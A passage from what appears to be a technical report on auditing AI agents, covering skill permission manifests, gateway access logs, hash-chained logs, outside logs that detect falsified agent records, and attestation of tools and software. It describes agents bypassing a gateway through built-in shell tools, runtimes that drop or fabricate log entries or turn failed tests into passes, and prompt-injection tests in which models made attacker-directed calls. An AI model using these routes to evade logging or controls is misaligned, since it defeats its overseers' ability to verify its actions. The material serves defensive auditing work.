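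Runtimes also differ in how they handle the field. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies it when authorising tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, ignores it. An auditor therefore has to identify the runtime before interpreting the file. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) recommends that security requirements for skills separate the capabilities an author claims from the permissions a runtime enforces.

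### Why Android apps erred in the other direction

Researchers who compared declared with actual access on older platforms, including Android, browser extensions and Alexa voice apps, mostly found the reverse error, with developers requesting more permissions than their software needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app could not use a permission it had not requested, so an omission broke the app and the developer noticed, while an unnecessary request broke nothing. A skill still works when its declaration omits a permission, so nobody has much reason to correct the omission.

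Enforcement made an Android app's permission list useful to auditors even when it was inflated, because the app could not directly access anything outside the list, though other apps might still act on its behalf. A skill's list sets no such limit, and because so many lists are overstated, it is not a reliable minimum either. Li and colleagues consider ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, the only widely deployed extension mechanism for language models whose manifest bound the plugin to a reviewable set of actions.

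*SkillGuard* (2026) describes a way to restore enforcement. The runtime intercepts each tool call, determines which capability the call needs and checks it against the permissions in the skill's manifest. If the manifest doesn't cover the call, or the permission is a dangerous one, the user decides whether to allow it. Skill authors would then have a reason not to omit permissions, since omissions would cause extra prompts for users. They might well request too many instead, as Android developers did, but an auditor can work with an inflated list more easily than with an empty one.

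### What one sandbox run adds

Pandey and colleagues also ran all but three of the skills once, in an isolated sandbox, and recorded what happened.

| Capability | Evidence in the files | Recorded in the sandbox run |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | about 50% of skills | 8% |
| Network access | 31% | 5% |
| Credential access | 13% | 5% |
| Writing files | 31% | 41% |

The researchers say the gap arises because a single session runs few of a bundle's code paths. In one family of skills, a setup script rewrites the agent's own configuration. No instruction file mentions the script, so the sandbox never ran it, though a person reading the folder would see it.

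The sandbox figures need careful interpretation, however. The test agent itself writes files and runs commands, and most skills had no control run without the skill. That may be why file writing appeared more often in the sandbox than in the files. In the smaller group that did have control runs, shell use and environment reads appeared in every control run. Shell use and environment reads were also each recorded for exactly 518 skills, the same number that a second language model analysed. The 8% may therefore reflect how one batch was recorded rather than how often skills use a shell.

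Running the skills in a sandbox revealed risks that reading their files had missed. Of the 3,339 skills with at least one risk finding, 1,653 had findings only from reading, 708 only from the sandbox, and 978 from both. Reading found unvetted outside components in 703 skills, compared with one for the sandbox. The sandbox more often found effects spreading beyond the component that caused them, in 730 skills compared with 526. An auditor with time for only one method would flag more skills by reading the files, but would miss about a fifth of those flagged by the two methods together.

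The whole study depends on a scanner built and operated by Metano Labs, which employs three of the five authors. No third party evaluated the scanner, and the researchers had no external ground truth for its labels. They read in full 140 skills that it had judged benign and found no missed threats, but that check was for malice and provides little evidence that the capability labels behind the 59% are right. The raw reports are not public. The sample also leaves out the most and least popular skills, and one publisher supplied 266 of the sampled skills, so the percentages are not rates for either marketplace as a whole.

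### Automated checks for excessive permissions

An agent can have too much access even if its declaration is accurate. If the invoice company had declared the administrator's key, the claim that R lies within D would hold, but the agent would have a key it doesn't need. Security researchers call this over-privilege, and several have tried to detect it automatically.

Whether access is excessive depends on the task. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count an action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or the task succeeds without it. One skill in their study charts the user's working sessions, but it also tells the agent to collect network settings and command history and to send data to an outside Telegram account. Uploading a report could be proper if the user had asked for it, so a skill's files alone cannot always show whether an action is excessive.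 After replaying skills on generated tasks, they confirmed over-privilege in 6,590 of 68,312 skills.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the best available benchmark for checks that read only a configuration. It uses 1,187 agent configurations from six sources to test how well a check identifies declared capabilities that a task did not need. It scores the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. A baseline rule that flags every capability misses nothing and scored 0.601, although it is useless in practice.

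A combination of five rules based on published security guidance scored 0.654 and caught 91% of the excess. Together, these figures imply that about half the rules' alarms were wrong. A language model did slightly better, scoring 0.695 against the rules' 0.648 on the configurations that both had judged. Both methods scored only slightly higher than flagging everything.

The average also hides large differences between sources, which Zhao sets out separately:

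| Source | How the researchers decided what was excess | Flag everything | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (agent framework) | Two language models agreed | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n (workflow software) | Two language models agreed | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| MCP servers | Two language models agreed | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| InjecAgent (attack benchmark) | Attackers' tools counted as excess | 0.750 | 0.961 |
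| SWE-agent (coding agent) | The agent did not use the tool in one run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Synthetic | Researchers added surplus tools | 0.763 | 0.842 |

The score of 0.961 on InjecAgent means little because every configuration there lists the needed tool first. A rule that keeps the first entry and flags the rest scores 1.000 without reading the tool names. On SWE-agent, a tool that went unused once may still be needed another time. Zhao and colleagues regard CrewAI and n8n as the sources that give real evidence about the methods. The rules beat the baseline on both, but the labelling models also agreed least on these two sources.

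An auditor could reasonably use such a checker to decide which of several hundred agents to examine first. But the checker can't clear any of them, because every method in this test starts from the declared capabilities and would miss a shell that the configuration omits.

### What the invoice agent's files would reveal

An auditor with complete files would have a fair chance of finding all four of the invoice agent's discrepancies, or at least a reason to suspect them. The storage key is the easiest to find if a configuration file contains it. Many systems supply secrets only when a program starts, so the file may show only a variable's name. If that name mentions storage administration, the auditor should still ask about it.

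An auditor who reads only the tool lists of MCP servers will miss the shell, because it is part of the runtime and no server lists it. The runtime's own code, settings or documentation should show it.

For the payment tool, a check like DCIChecker could detect that the description mentions approved suppliers while the code accepts any payee. But if the tool's vendor updated the description along with the code, the two would match. The auditor would then have to compare the code with the company's declaration or with the version the company approved. A stored hash of the approved version makes the second comparison quick.

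The files would also show the connection to the second agent, and that agent's configuration would show its rights. No file can establish how the second agent responds to the invoice agent's requests.

These comparisons assume that the operator hands everything over. A deceptive operator could delete the key from the copy, omit the settings file that enables the shell, or supply last month's version of the payment tool. An auditor can make this much harder by copying the files from the live machine without notice.

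Even an honest operator may be unable to supply all the code. Some tool servers run on another company's machines, and the operator sees only their descriptions. Programs also download other people's code when they are installed or started. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that relied on such outside code, 2,830 did not fix the version of at least one component. Even if an auditor read every file in such a skill, the agent could later run different code.

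## Access logs kept by gateways

Configuration files show what an operator set up, but not what the agent did. An auditor who wants to know that needs a record made while the agent was running, preferably by another program. A gateway between the agent and its tools can write this record, since it handles every call sent through it.

### One payment through a gateway

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes an open-source gateway that runs on a separate machine, where the agent has no credentials to read or change the rules. With a gateway like this, one payment by the invoice agent would take five steps:

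1. The gateway identifies the caller. The employee's message to the agent carries an HMAC, a code computed from the message and a secret key that the employee and the gateway share. The gateway recomputes the code and rejects messages that are out of date or that it has already received. The agent's tool call must then cite the latest message that passed.
2. It checks the policy: whether this employee's role may use the payment tool, whether the payee is on the approved list, whether the amount is within 500 euros, and whether the agent has made too many calls.
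3. It allows or refuses the call. Under aiAuthZ's default policy, it refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list.
4. It writes the decision and the reason to its log.
5. If it allowed the call, it forwards the call to the payment tool and adds any credential the tool needs.

By default, the aiAuthZ gateway only returns a verdict and leaves the runtime to make the call. Its log then shows, for example, that it allowed a payment of 400 euros, but not that the payment happened or that the runtime sent the same amount.

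The order of the last two steps matters too. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for agent logs, requires high-risk systems to write an entry before any action that moves money, and expects a second entry with the outcome. A refusal logged only after the action is no evidence that anything stopped it. Writing first also helps if the gateway crashes partway through a payment, because the log will have an entry with no outcome, which an auditor can follow up.

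### What an entry has to record

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, set out a minimum for audit logs. Their draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes an identity scheme for agents called AIMS. The log must record seven things:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
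- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any assessment of the agent's software and surroundings that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

Zhao points out that the September version of AIMS leaves out the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient. A conforming entry for the invoice agent could therefore record only that the agent asked to make a payment on an employee's behalf at 10:02 and that the gateway approved the request. The auditor could not tell whether the payment was 400 euros to an approved supplier or 40,000 euros to a stranger. AIMS also leaves the format of the record to implementers, according to another draft submitted to the IETF.

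To check the invoice company's declaration, an auditor would need at least these further fields:

| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Payee, amount and invoice number | The declaration limits the payee and the amount, and the invoice number helps match the entry to the bank's record |
| Version of the policy and of the approved list | The company may have approved a supplier only after paying it |
| Hash of the payment tool's code | A new hash shows when the tool changed |
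| Program that wrote the entry | An entry by the agent's own software is weaker evidence than one by the gateway |
| Outcome | The bank may have rejected a payment that the gateway allowed |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a format that covers most of this. The format stores the proposed action and its arguments separately from the command that actually ran, so an auditor can spot any difference between them. It also stores hashes of the agent's code and of its tool wrappers, the local code through which the agent calls a tool. These hashes would reveal a change to the invoice agent's payment tool if the changed code ran locally, but not if the supplier changed only the code on its own server, because the wrapper would stay the same.

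### A three-entry hash chain

Sharif, Kodathala, and Bindschaedler and colleagues all link their log entries in a hash chain. Real chains use the SHA-256 function, which takes too long to calculate by hand, but simpler arithmetic shows the principle. In this example, each payment's hash is the previous hash multiplied by 7, plus the amount in euros, reduced to the remainder after dividing by 97. The first payment uses 0 as the previous hash.

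| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Hash (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 7 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 23 |
| 2 | 900 | 7 × 23 + 900 = 1,061 | 91 |
| 3 | 75 | 7 × 91 + 75 = 712 | 33 |

The second payment breaks the 500-euro limit. If someone later changes the amount to 490, the auditor recalculates the hash, gets 69 instead of 91, and knows that the entry has changed. If whoever changed the amount also replaces the 91 with 69, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the recalculated hash is 73 but the recorded hash is still 33.

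An editor who also replaces that hash has rewritten the chain from the second entry on. The chain now reads 23, 69, 73, and every calculation works. Only someone outside who had noted the original 33 could detect the change. Such a note is called a checkpoint. It also protects against someone cutting entries off the end, since the first two entries alone form a valid chain.

Now suppose that the logging software never wrote the 900-euro payment. The log contains payments of 120 and 75 euros, with hashes 23 and 42, and recalculating the hashes gives the same values. A checkpoint wouldn't reveal the missing payment either, because the outside party would have received 42 in the first place.

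The toy hash has one weakness that SHA-256 lacks. Changing 900 to 415 also gives 91, so that particular edit would pass unnoticed.

Someone still has to deposit the checkpoints. aiAuthZ supplies the latest hash on request, but Kodathala leaves the operator to store it elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues group entries into batches and record one hash per batch on a public blockchain, so two companies in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on who would hold the hashes. With 100 entries per batch, they put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 entries. An intruder who takes over the logging machine can still alter entries whose batch hash is not yet on the blockchain, and can write false entries from then on.

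The operator can do the same without breaking in. Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway holds every employee's secret key and could therefore produce a valid HMAC itself. The operator can use the log to confirm that an employee sent a message, but an outsider who distrusts the operator cannot. If each employee signed with a private key that the gateway never held, the outsider could check the signature without relying on the operator.

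### What the gateway stopped in tests

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers tried to misuse live agents. Each model faced each attack five times, and a single dangerous tool call in any run counted as an attempt. Fourteen models faced all eight attacks. Claude Fable 5 refused all of them, and the two weakest refused only three each. Qwen3 Max faced only four attacks and refused one. The models attempted a dangerous call in 44 of the 116 combinations of model and attack.

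The gateway blocked all 44. Kodathala cautions against reading much into this, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the agent's owner and the caller in the test was someone else. The result does show that the software applied its policy consistently, taking at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. It also shows why an operator shouldn't rely on the model to refuse.

A second test was closer to the invoice agent's job. It used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in text that the agent reads. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven calls that the two tested models made on the attackers' behalf, which included payments and password changes. It also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, and when there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

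Checking the caller's identity gave no protection in this test, because the hidden instructions reached the gateway under the legitimate user's name. Any protection came from the list of payees. Neither model completed an attack when run without any defence, so the test is better evidence of a strict list's drawbacks than of its benefits.

### Calls that never reach the gateway

In Kodathala's tests with two agent runtimes that still had their own shell, file and web tools enabled, the model performed the sensitive action with those tools and never consulted the gateway. This is the paper's most important finding for an auditor, but it is reported in one sentence without counts, so we don't know how often it happens. The invoice agent could use its shell to bypass the gateway in the same way, and the gateway's log would still look normal.

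Kodathala offers three remedies, ranked from weakest to strongest. A configuration check reads the runtime's settings and fails if built-in tools that duplicate the gateway's functions are enabled alongside it. In a test, the check passed a locked-down configuration and rejected one that left such tools on. Kodathala recommends running it with every software change, since one forgotten setting silently defeats the gateway. For an auditor, the usual drawback is that the file checked might not be the one in use.

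The next remedy puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host's files. Shell commands could still run there, but they could not contact the bank or the storage service directly. An auditor can test the network restriction by trying to open outside connections from the agent's machine.

In the third remedy, which Kodathala considers the strongest, all secrets stay on the gateway and the agent refers to them by name. The gateway inserts the real secret only after authorising a call, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no credential to use.

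This ranking assumes that the gateway holds every secret. The administrator's storage key got into the invoice agent's environment by accident, and moving the payment credentials to the gateway would leave it there. The shell could still read and use the key. For this agent, the restricted network would be the better protection, and an operator could easily use both. Kodathala reports an end-to-end result only for the configuration check.

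### Comparing the agent's log with an outside record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the runtime writes a false log. They first examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the runtime. Three had an append-only log, but the runtime wrote it.

They then gave a coding agent called aider a hash chain over its own log and made it falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the agent left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. In this experiment, the one Zhao cites, the hash chain caught none of the 28 falsified logs and an outside log caught them all.

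The outside log recorded events at two points the runtime could not avoid. A proxy stored every request to the model and every reply, while a separate monitor recorded every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared the outside log with the agent's own log. Events missing from the agent's log were omissions, and entries that appeared only in the agent's log were fabricated or altered.

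Those 28 runs were an easy test, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. For a harder test, they fixed all their comparison rules before doing 84 new runs on three runtimes. The method detected 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for fabrications raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs. In an earlier test, the method detected 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. The false alarms fell to one only after the researchers read the logs and added more exceptions. An auditor facing an unfamiliar log format should therefore expect some false alarms at first.

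The comparison also turned up a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from its log in 19 of 28 runs. An honest operator could easily produce a log with such gaps, so a missing entry alone is not a sign of deception.

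Comparing a log with a second one is a better way to detect tampering than reading the first more carefully. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs. One AI model detected 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37% of the altered copies.

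Dai and colleagues also considered a runtime that gives false results to both the model and the log. In 14 runs, software was set to change any failed test result to a pass before it reached either one. The proxy recorded the false result, but the process monitor recorded that the test program had ended with an error. This revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test failed.

The method assumes that the operator is honest, since the operator runs the outside log. The researchers partly addressed this by retrieving the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, all of which matched. Those copies show what the model requested but not what the tools did. The experiments also covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The invoice agent might run for months and use tools on other companies' machines, which the process monitor can't observe.

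The 84 runs also show that restricting the network is practical. Dai and colleagues made the logging proxy the only network exit from each run, and no outside connection succeeded.

### Three logs of the same emails

An auditor in an ordinary company rarely gets such a purpose-built second log, but may get several existing logs. Zhao's constructed case of the document agent is an example. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Stated so that an auditor can check it, the claim is that for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, a signed-in person had already approved a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash.

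The agent's software logs what it sent, an authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs each delivery. Zhao examines the claim under five states of the evidence.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the configuration, which allows email to any address and includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | A person approved the grant at 10:02:11, the agent sent the email at 10:02:14 and the gateway delivered it at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment in all three logs | This email complied |
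| C | The agent's chat interface recorded a confirmation and the gateway delivered the email, but the authorization server has no matching grant | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is false |
| D | The agent's entry names no grant, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour | This email is undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and contains three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | The fourth email is undecidable |

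In state C, someone apparently clicked a button to confirm the email. Kasselman and colleagues say that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and that the runtime must tie them to a grant from the authorization server. The absence of a grant shows a violation only if the server's log is complete. In state D, the log also contains no grant, but one may have been recorded in the hour that was lost. An auditor would be wrong to report a violation there, but should report the lost log as a separate finding.

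State E is the one a hash chain could not have revealed. The agent may have sent the fourth email by some other route, its software may have failed to log it, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which of these happened until the mail gateway also records which program sent each message.

The invoice agent could easily run into the same problem. If the bank lists 41 payments in March and the gateway's log contains 40, the extra payment came from something that used the payment server's credential. If several programs share that credential, the bank's record alone won't show which one made the payment.

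*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes making this kind of comparison routine. The user's system, the agent and the outside service would each log its own part of an interaction, and requests would carry a shared identifier so that an auditor could join the entries later. Agents could also store their own logs and send copies to each other, but Kühlewind and Birkholz note that this requires more trust in whoever runs the agent than an outside store would.

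### Privacy and retention

A log detailed enough to check payments also reveals whom the company pays and how much. Zhao suggests that the independent log keep only the fields the decision rule needs. Anyone who can read a log containing complete access tokens might use them, so Kasselman and colleagues repeat the standard advice to record a token's identifier or hash instead.

Sharif goes further and forbids raw inputs and outputs. The log records a tool's arguments only as a hash. An auditor can check a payment order supplied by the company against the hash, but cannot read the payee or the amount from the log alone. The hash may not keep these details secret, however. There are only 50,000 possible amounts up to 500 euros, counting in cents, so someone who knew the approved suppliers and could guess the other arguments could hash every combination until one matched.

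Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each entry under a separate key. An auditor investigating three payments receives three keys and can read only those entries. This suits a dispute over particular payments, but to confirm that every payment in March complied, the auditor would need the keys to all of them. If that is too intrusive, the auditor can check a sample, provided that the auditor chooses it, because an operator would avoid the payments that did not comply.

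Deleting old entries can break a hash chain. aiAuthZ avoids this by hashing each decision and a digest of its content, so the gateway can later erase the encrypted content and leave the chain intact. Sharif instead replaces a deleted entry with a "tombstone" that gives the reason and the original hash, and tells auditors to accept the resulting break. A company could use a tombstone to honour a person's request for erasure, or to delete the record of the 900-euro payment. An auditor who finds tombstones should ask to see the erasure requests that justify them.

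With either method, the auditor can no longer check a payee after the deletion. Sharif recommends keeping entries for at least 12 months for systems that EU law classes as high-risk and six months for others. If an agent's entries are kept for only six months, an auditor who reviews it annually could find that half the year's entries have been deleted.

The logs need little extra storage by comparison. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system adds 512 bytes per entry, or about 51 megabytes for 100,000 entries. Dai and colleagues needed an outside log 1.08 times the size of the logs it was used to check. They stored 2.78 times as much because two of the runtimes rewrote their whole file at every step and they kept each version.

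### Promises of completeness

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design in which every decision about an agent's actions produces a "structured, complete, tamper-evident" record. Bindschaedler and colleagues, by contrast, call completeness an "explicit non-goal" and guarantee only the integrity of events that reach their recorder.

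The two positions are more compatible than they look. Tallam's system can intervene at seven points in an agent's work, from forming a plan to writing the log, and it records each decision it makes. An action that bypasses all seven points leaves no record, because the system makes no decision about it. The log is therefore complete only if the agent cannot bypass the checks. Tallam argues from the system's design that it cannot, but has not formally proved this and has so far built only the core of the policy engine. Sharif's claim that an agent cannot suppress the log of its actions when an independent program writes it depends on the same condition.

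Entries can also disappear after a call has reached the logging software. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured a log file that several programs wrote to at once. With two writers, 9.66% of the entries vanished without any error message, and with eight writers the loss was 31.32%. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by passing all entries through a single writer. If the software numbers entries consecutively before writing them, a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbering. An auditor can test for lost entries by sending a few hundred harmless calls at once and counting the entries.

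### The invoice agent's shell and storage key

Suppose the invoice agent opened its shell, found the administrator's key and used it to copy files from the company's storage. The gateway's log would not record any of this. Comparing that log with the bank's would not help, because no money moved. A process monitor on the agent's machine would have recorded the shell command, and the storage provider's log would show the access, though under the administrator's name.

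Even complete logs would not show the shell or the key if the agent never used them, but the gateway can still restrict the agent. If the agent's machine can reach only the gateway, and the gateway refuses all calls to the storage service, the agent cannot use the key directly. The key remains in G but drops out of R, unless some program the agent can still reach will use it on the agent's behalf. The second agent might do so if the invoice agent can send it the key in a message.

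The auditor would have to confirm that this barrier was in place for the whole period, which a log of calls doesn't show. The entries that Kodathala describes cover authentication attempts and decisions on tool calls, but not changes to the policy. If someone allowed storage calls for an hour and then restored the old rule, and the agent made no such call in that hour, the log would show no trace of the change. Sharif's format does include entries for configuration changes. The auditor should ask for those entries, along with the history of the network rules, from someone outside the team that runs the agent.

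## Attesting which tools and software an agent loaded

A gateway's log might show that the invoice agent called the payment tool on 20 March. If the log records only the tool's name, it would not show whether the supplier had rewritten the code behind that name a week earlier. To connect the call to the code, an auditor needs an attestation, a signed statement that ties a fact to whoever vouches for it. Here, the attestation would identify the software that the agent or its tool server loaded. The signer could be the operator, the tool's supplier or the processor that ran it.

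### Four things an attestation can cover

A company that calls its payment tool "attested" could mean any of four things:

| What the signer vouches for | What a valid attestation establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's description | The name, wording and argument schema match the approved ones | The code may ignore the list of approved suppliers |
| The tool's code | The program matches the approved version | Its bank credential may cover every account the company holds |
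| The agent's own software | The runtime around the model matches the approved version | The runtime may have connected to new tools since it started |
| The credentials attached | The tool server holds a certain credential with certain rights | The agent may hold other credentials that nobody listed |

Shi and colleagues found that about one in ten of the tools they measured had a description that did not match its code, so a valid attestation can cover a misleading description. The code also doesn't determine what a tool can access. Two companies could run payment tools with identical code, and therefore the same hash, but give one a credential for a single account and the other a credential for all accounts.

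### A certificate tied to a list of tools

An ordinary digital certificate ties a name to a public key, and it stays valid however much the agent's tools change. Zhou proposes a capability-bound certificate, which becomes useless when the tools change. Besides the agent's name and key, it contains:

- the model's provider, name and version
- a manifest that lists each tool with its version, a hash and its permissions
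- limits, such as the most sensitive class of credential the agent may use and how many further levels of agents it may appoint
- a statement of how closely someone could reproduce the agent's outputs by running the model again
- the dates between which the certificate is valid

The check then works as follows:

1. The issuer puts the manifest into a standard order and format, so that the same tools always produce the same text, and computes its SHA-256 hash.
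2. The issuer signs the certificate with this hash inside.
3. When the agent asks for a credential, a verifier checks the signatures from the agent's certificate up to an issuer it trusts. At each level the limits must be no looser than those of the level above.
4. The verifier computes the same hash over the tools the agent has now.
5. If the two hashes differ, the verifier refuses. If they match, it also checks that the credential is not too sensitive for this agent and that nobody has revoked the certificate.

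The agent's memories and conversations are not part of the hash, so its ordinary work leaves the certificate valid.

An example can use the arithmetic from the three-entry hash chain instead of SHA-256. It takes the tools in alphabetical order and replaces each payment amount with a number that represents the hash of the tool's code. The certificate contains 49, the result for the two tools the company certified.

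| Tools at run time | Calculation | Hash | Verifier's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay supplier (58), read invoices (31) | 7 × 58 + 31 = 437 | 49 | Continue |
| The same two, then web browser (12) | 7 × 49 + 12 = 355 | 64 | Refuse |
| Altered pay supplier (60), read invoices (31) | 7 × 60 + 31 = 451 | 63 | Refuse |

Removing a tool would also change the hash. The verifier can tell that the list has changed but not how, so someone has to compare the old and new manifests.

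Zhou tested the system on a group of five agents that made real calls to Claude models. The system detected all seven attacks. The certificate checks caught five, including an added tool and a tool with altered code. There were no false alarms in 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls. Because Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence, the result shows that the checks work as intended but is weaker evidence that they would withstand an inventive attacker.

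An operator could easily repeat the check at every tool call, which would leave the agent no time to use an uncertified tool between checks. Verification took 97 microseconds, about the time needed to check three signatures, and hashing a manifest of ten tools took another 5 microseconds. A typical tool call takes between 50 and 500 milliseconds.

### Revealing only part of the certificate

In the basic version, the verifier must see the whole manifest. A company may not want its business partners to know which tools it uses, so Zhou also describes a version with selective disclosure, in which the agent reveals some entries and proves statements about the others without revealing them, for example that its model is on a permitted list. Verification then takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as in the basic version but still short compared with a tool call.

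An auditor should be wary of this version because it can hide tools. If the invoice company reveals only the entries for its payment tool and invoice reader, the auditor learns that the certificate contains both but cannot rule out a hidden entry for a web browser. To support a claim of "nothing else", the auditor would need either the full manifest or a proof covering every hidden entry, such as a proof that each is on a list the auditor has approved.

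### Who supplies the list

Zhou's algorithm takes the list of current tools as an input, so its comparison is reliable only if that list is accurate. If the agent's runtime supplies the list, a deceptive operator can make the runtime report the two certified tools and omit the browser. A gateway could instead build the list from what the tool servers offer, but it would still miss the invoice agent's shell, which no server offers.

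Zhou assumes that the organisation above the agent is honest, but in most companies that organisation is the operator. The operator could issue a certificate that includes the browser in the morning and switch back to the old certificate in the afternoon. The auditor therefore needs every certificate issued during the period, preferably from a transparency log, a public record whose entries the operator cannot change or delete.

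The refusal also affects only credentials that the agent has to request. The administrator's storage key is already in the invoice agent's environment, so the agent can use it without the verifier's approval. The manifest doesn't list the key because it isn't a tool.

The second agent causes a different problem. Zhou proves that colluding agents can access no more than the combined total of what each could access alone. The invoice agent's declaration rules out most of that total, because the total includes everything the second agent may access.

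A certified shell would be nearly as troublesome as a hidden one. Zhou acknowledges that the manifest can record that an agent has a shell, but not what the agent will run in it. The hash would still match no matter which commands the agent ran.

### Closed-source tools and automatic renewal

For an open-source tool, the manifest contains a hash of the source code. For a closed-source tool, the issuer has no code to hash, so the manifest contains a hash of the public descriptor, which consists of the tool's name, version and interface schema. If the supplier changes the program on its own server without changing the descriptor, the verifier will still approve the tool. Zhou acknowledges this and suggests that replaying the agent's past work might reveal the change.

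Frequent tool updates also create a lot of review work. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that each change weekly needs about 520 new certificates a year. Computing them takes almost no time, but Zhou's rules require a person or organisation to reauthorise every change. To reduce this work, Zhou proposes wildcards, such as one entry that covers a range of versions of a search tool, and short-lived certificates that renew automatically.

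Wildcards and automatic renewal could each undo the protection. A wildcard saves work only if the certificate no longer specifies the exact code, and when a certificate renews itself after a change, nobody has approved that change. An auditor who finds a wildcard in the manifest should assume that the tool could have changed at any time during the period.

### Signed records for individual tools

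The tool's supplier can also sign. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, propose that every MCP server publish a signed attestation record for each of its tools:

record = Sign(hash of definition ‖ version ‖ timestamp ‖ hash of dependencies)

The symbol ‖ means the server joins the items before signing them. Dependencies are code from other people that the tool uses. The client checks the record before every call.

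| Part of the record | Check | Attack it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Verify it with the server's public key | A false server that poses as the real one |
| Hash of definition | Compare it with the hash from the day of approval | A supplier that changes the tool after approval |
| Version | Refuse a version older than the last one | A return to an old version with known flaws |
| Hash of dependencies | Compare it with known good hashes | Malicious code in a component the tool relies on |
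| Timestamp | None specified | None specified, though it could help an auditor date the record |

No field in the record covers the tool's own code. The first hash covers only the tool's name, description and input schema, and the last covers third-party code. The payment tool's supplier could therefore rewrite the function that checks payees without changing any field, and the record would still pass every check.

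Acharya and Gupta list this among the unsolved problems. They suggest a solution would probably need reproducible builds, which let anyone produce an identical program from the same source code, as well as formal specifications and monitoring of what the tool does. They estimate that the checks would take less than 2 milliseconds per call but have not implemented the framework.

An operator that runs its own tool servers can close most of the gap. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design in which a server can start only from a signed software package whose hash the operator has fixed. The gateway separately hashes each tool's description at approval and quarantines the server if the description changes. The two hashes cover the code and the description, but for a server on a supplier's machine, the operator has only the hash of the description. The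 paper reports no measurements of how well the design works.

### Remote attestation by a processor

In all of these schemes, the signature comes from the operator or the supplier, either of which might be lying. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign a report about its own contents. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, TEEs separate three roles: a cloud provider runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. For an auditor, remote attestation has three stages:

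1. Measurement. As a program loads into the TEE, the processor computes a hash of its code.
2. Signed report. The processor signs the hash with an attestation key, which the chipmaker has certified as belonging to a genuine processor. The report usually includes a random number that the auditor has just sent, so that the operator cannot reuse an old report.
3. Comparison. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement of a version that the auditor trusts.

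If the operator supplies the reference value, a match shows that the expected program is running but not what that program does. It is much safer for the auditor to review the source code, build the program from it and calculate the value independently.

Otsuka and colleagues explain that a TEE is designed to protect a program even from the operating system and the owner of the hardware. If that protection holds, an operator with full control of the machine still can't swap the program or forge the report.

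Some companies use a cheaper form of attestation that relies on software alone. A program called SPIRE runs on each machine and issues short-lived identity documents to other programs. It first checks properties such as the requesting program's user account, the hash of its software package and the cloud machine it runs on. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses this approach in production, combined with standards for carrying identity and authorization between services. They describe Block's deployment as one of the first real-world demonstrations that the approach is workable.

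SPIRE works well for an honest operator that wants to exclude rogue programs. An auditor should ask which properties SPIRE checks, because if they don't include the hash of the software package, a changed program can receive the same identity as before. The operator also controls the operating system that supplies SPIRE's information, so an auditor who suspects deception needs hardware-based attestation. Zhou notes that most hosted model services do not currently run on hardware that supports this.

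### Why an attested agent can still gain tools

A measurement covers the program the processor loaded, but an agent gets its tools later, as data, when it asks an MCP server for a list. The invoice agent's runtime would therefore have the same measurement whether the server offered two tools or twenty. Zhou makes the same criticism of BAID, a system that proves mathematically which program an agent ran, because the program stays the same when the agent discovers a new tool.

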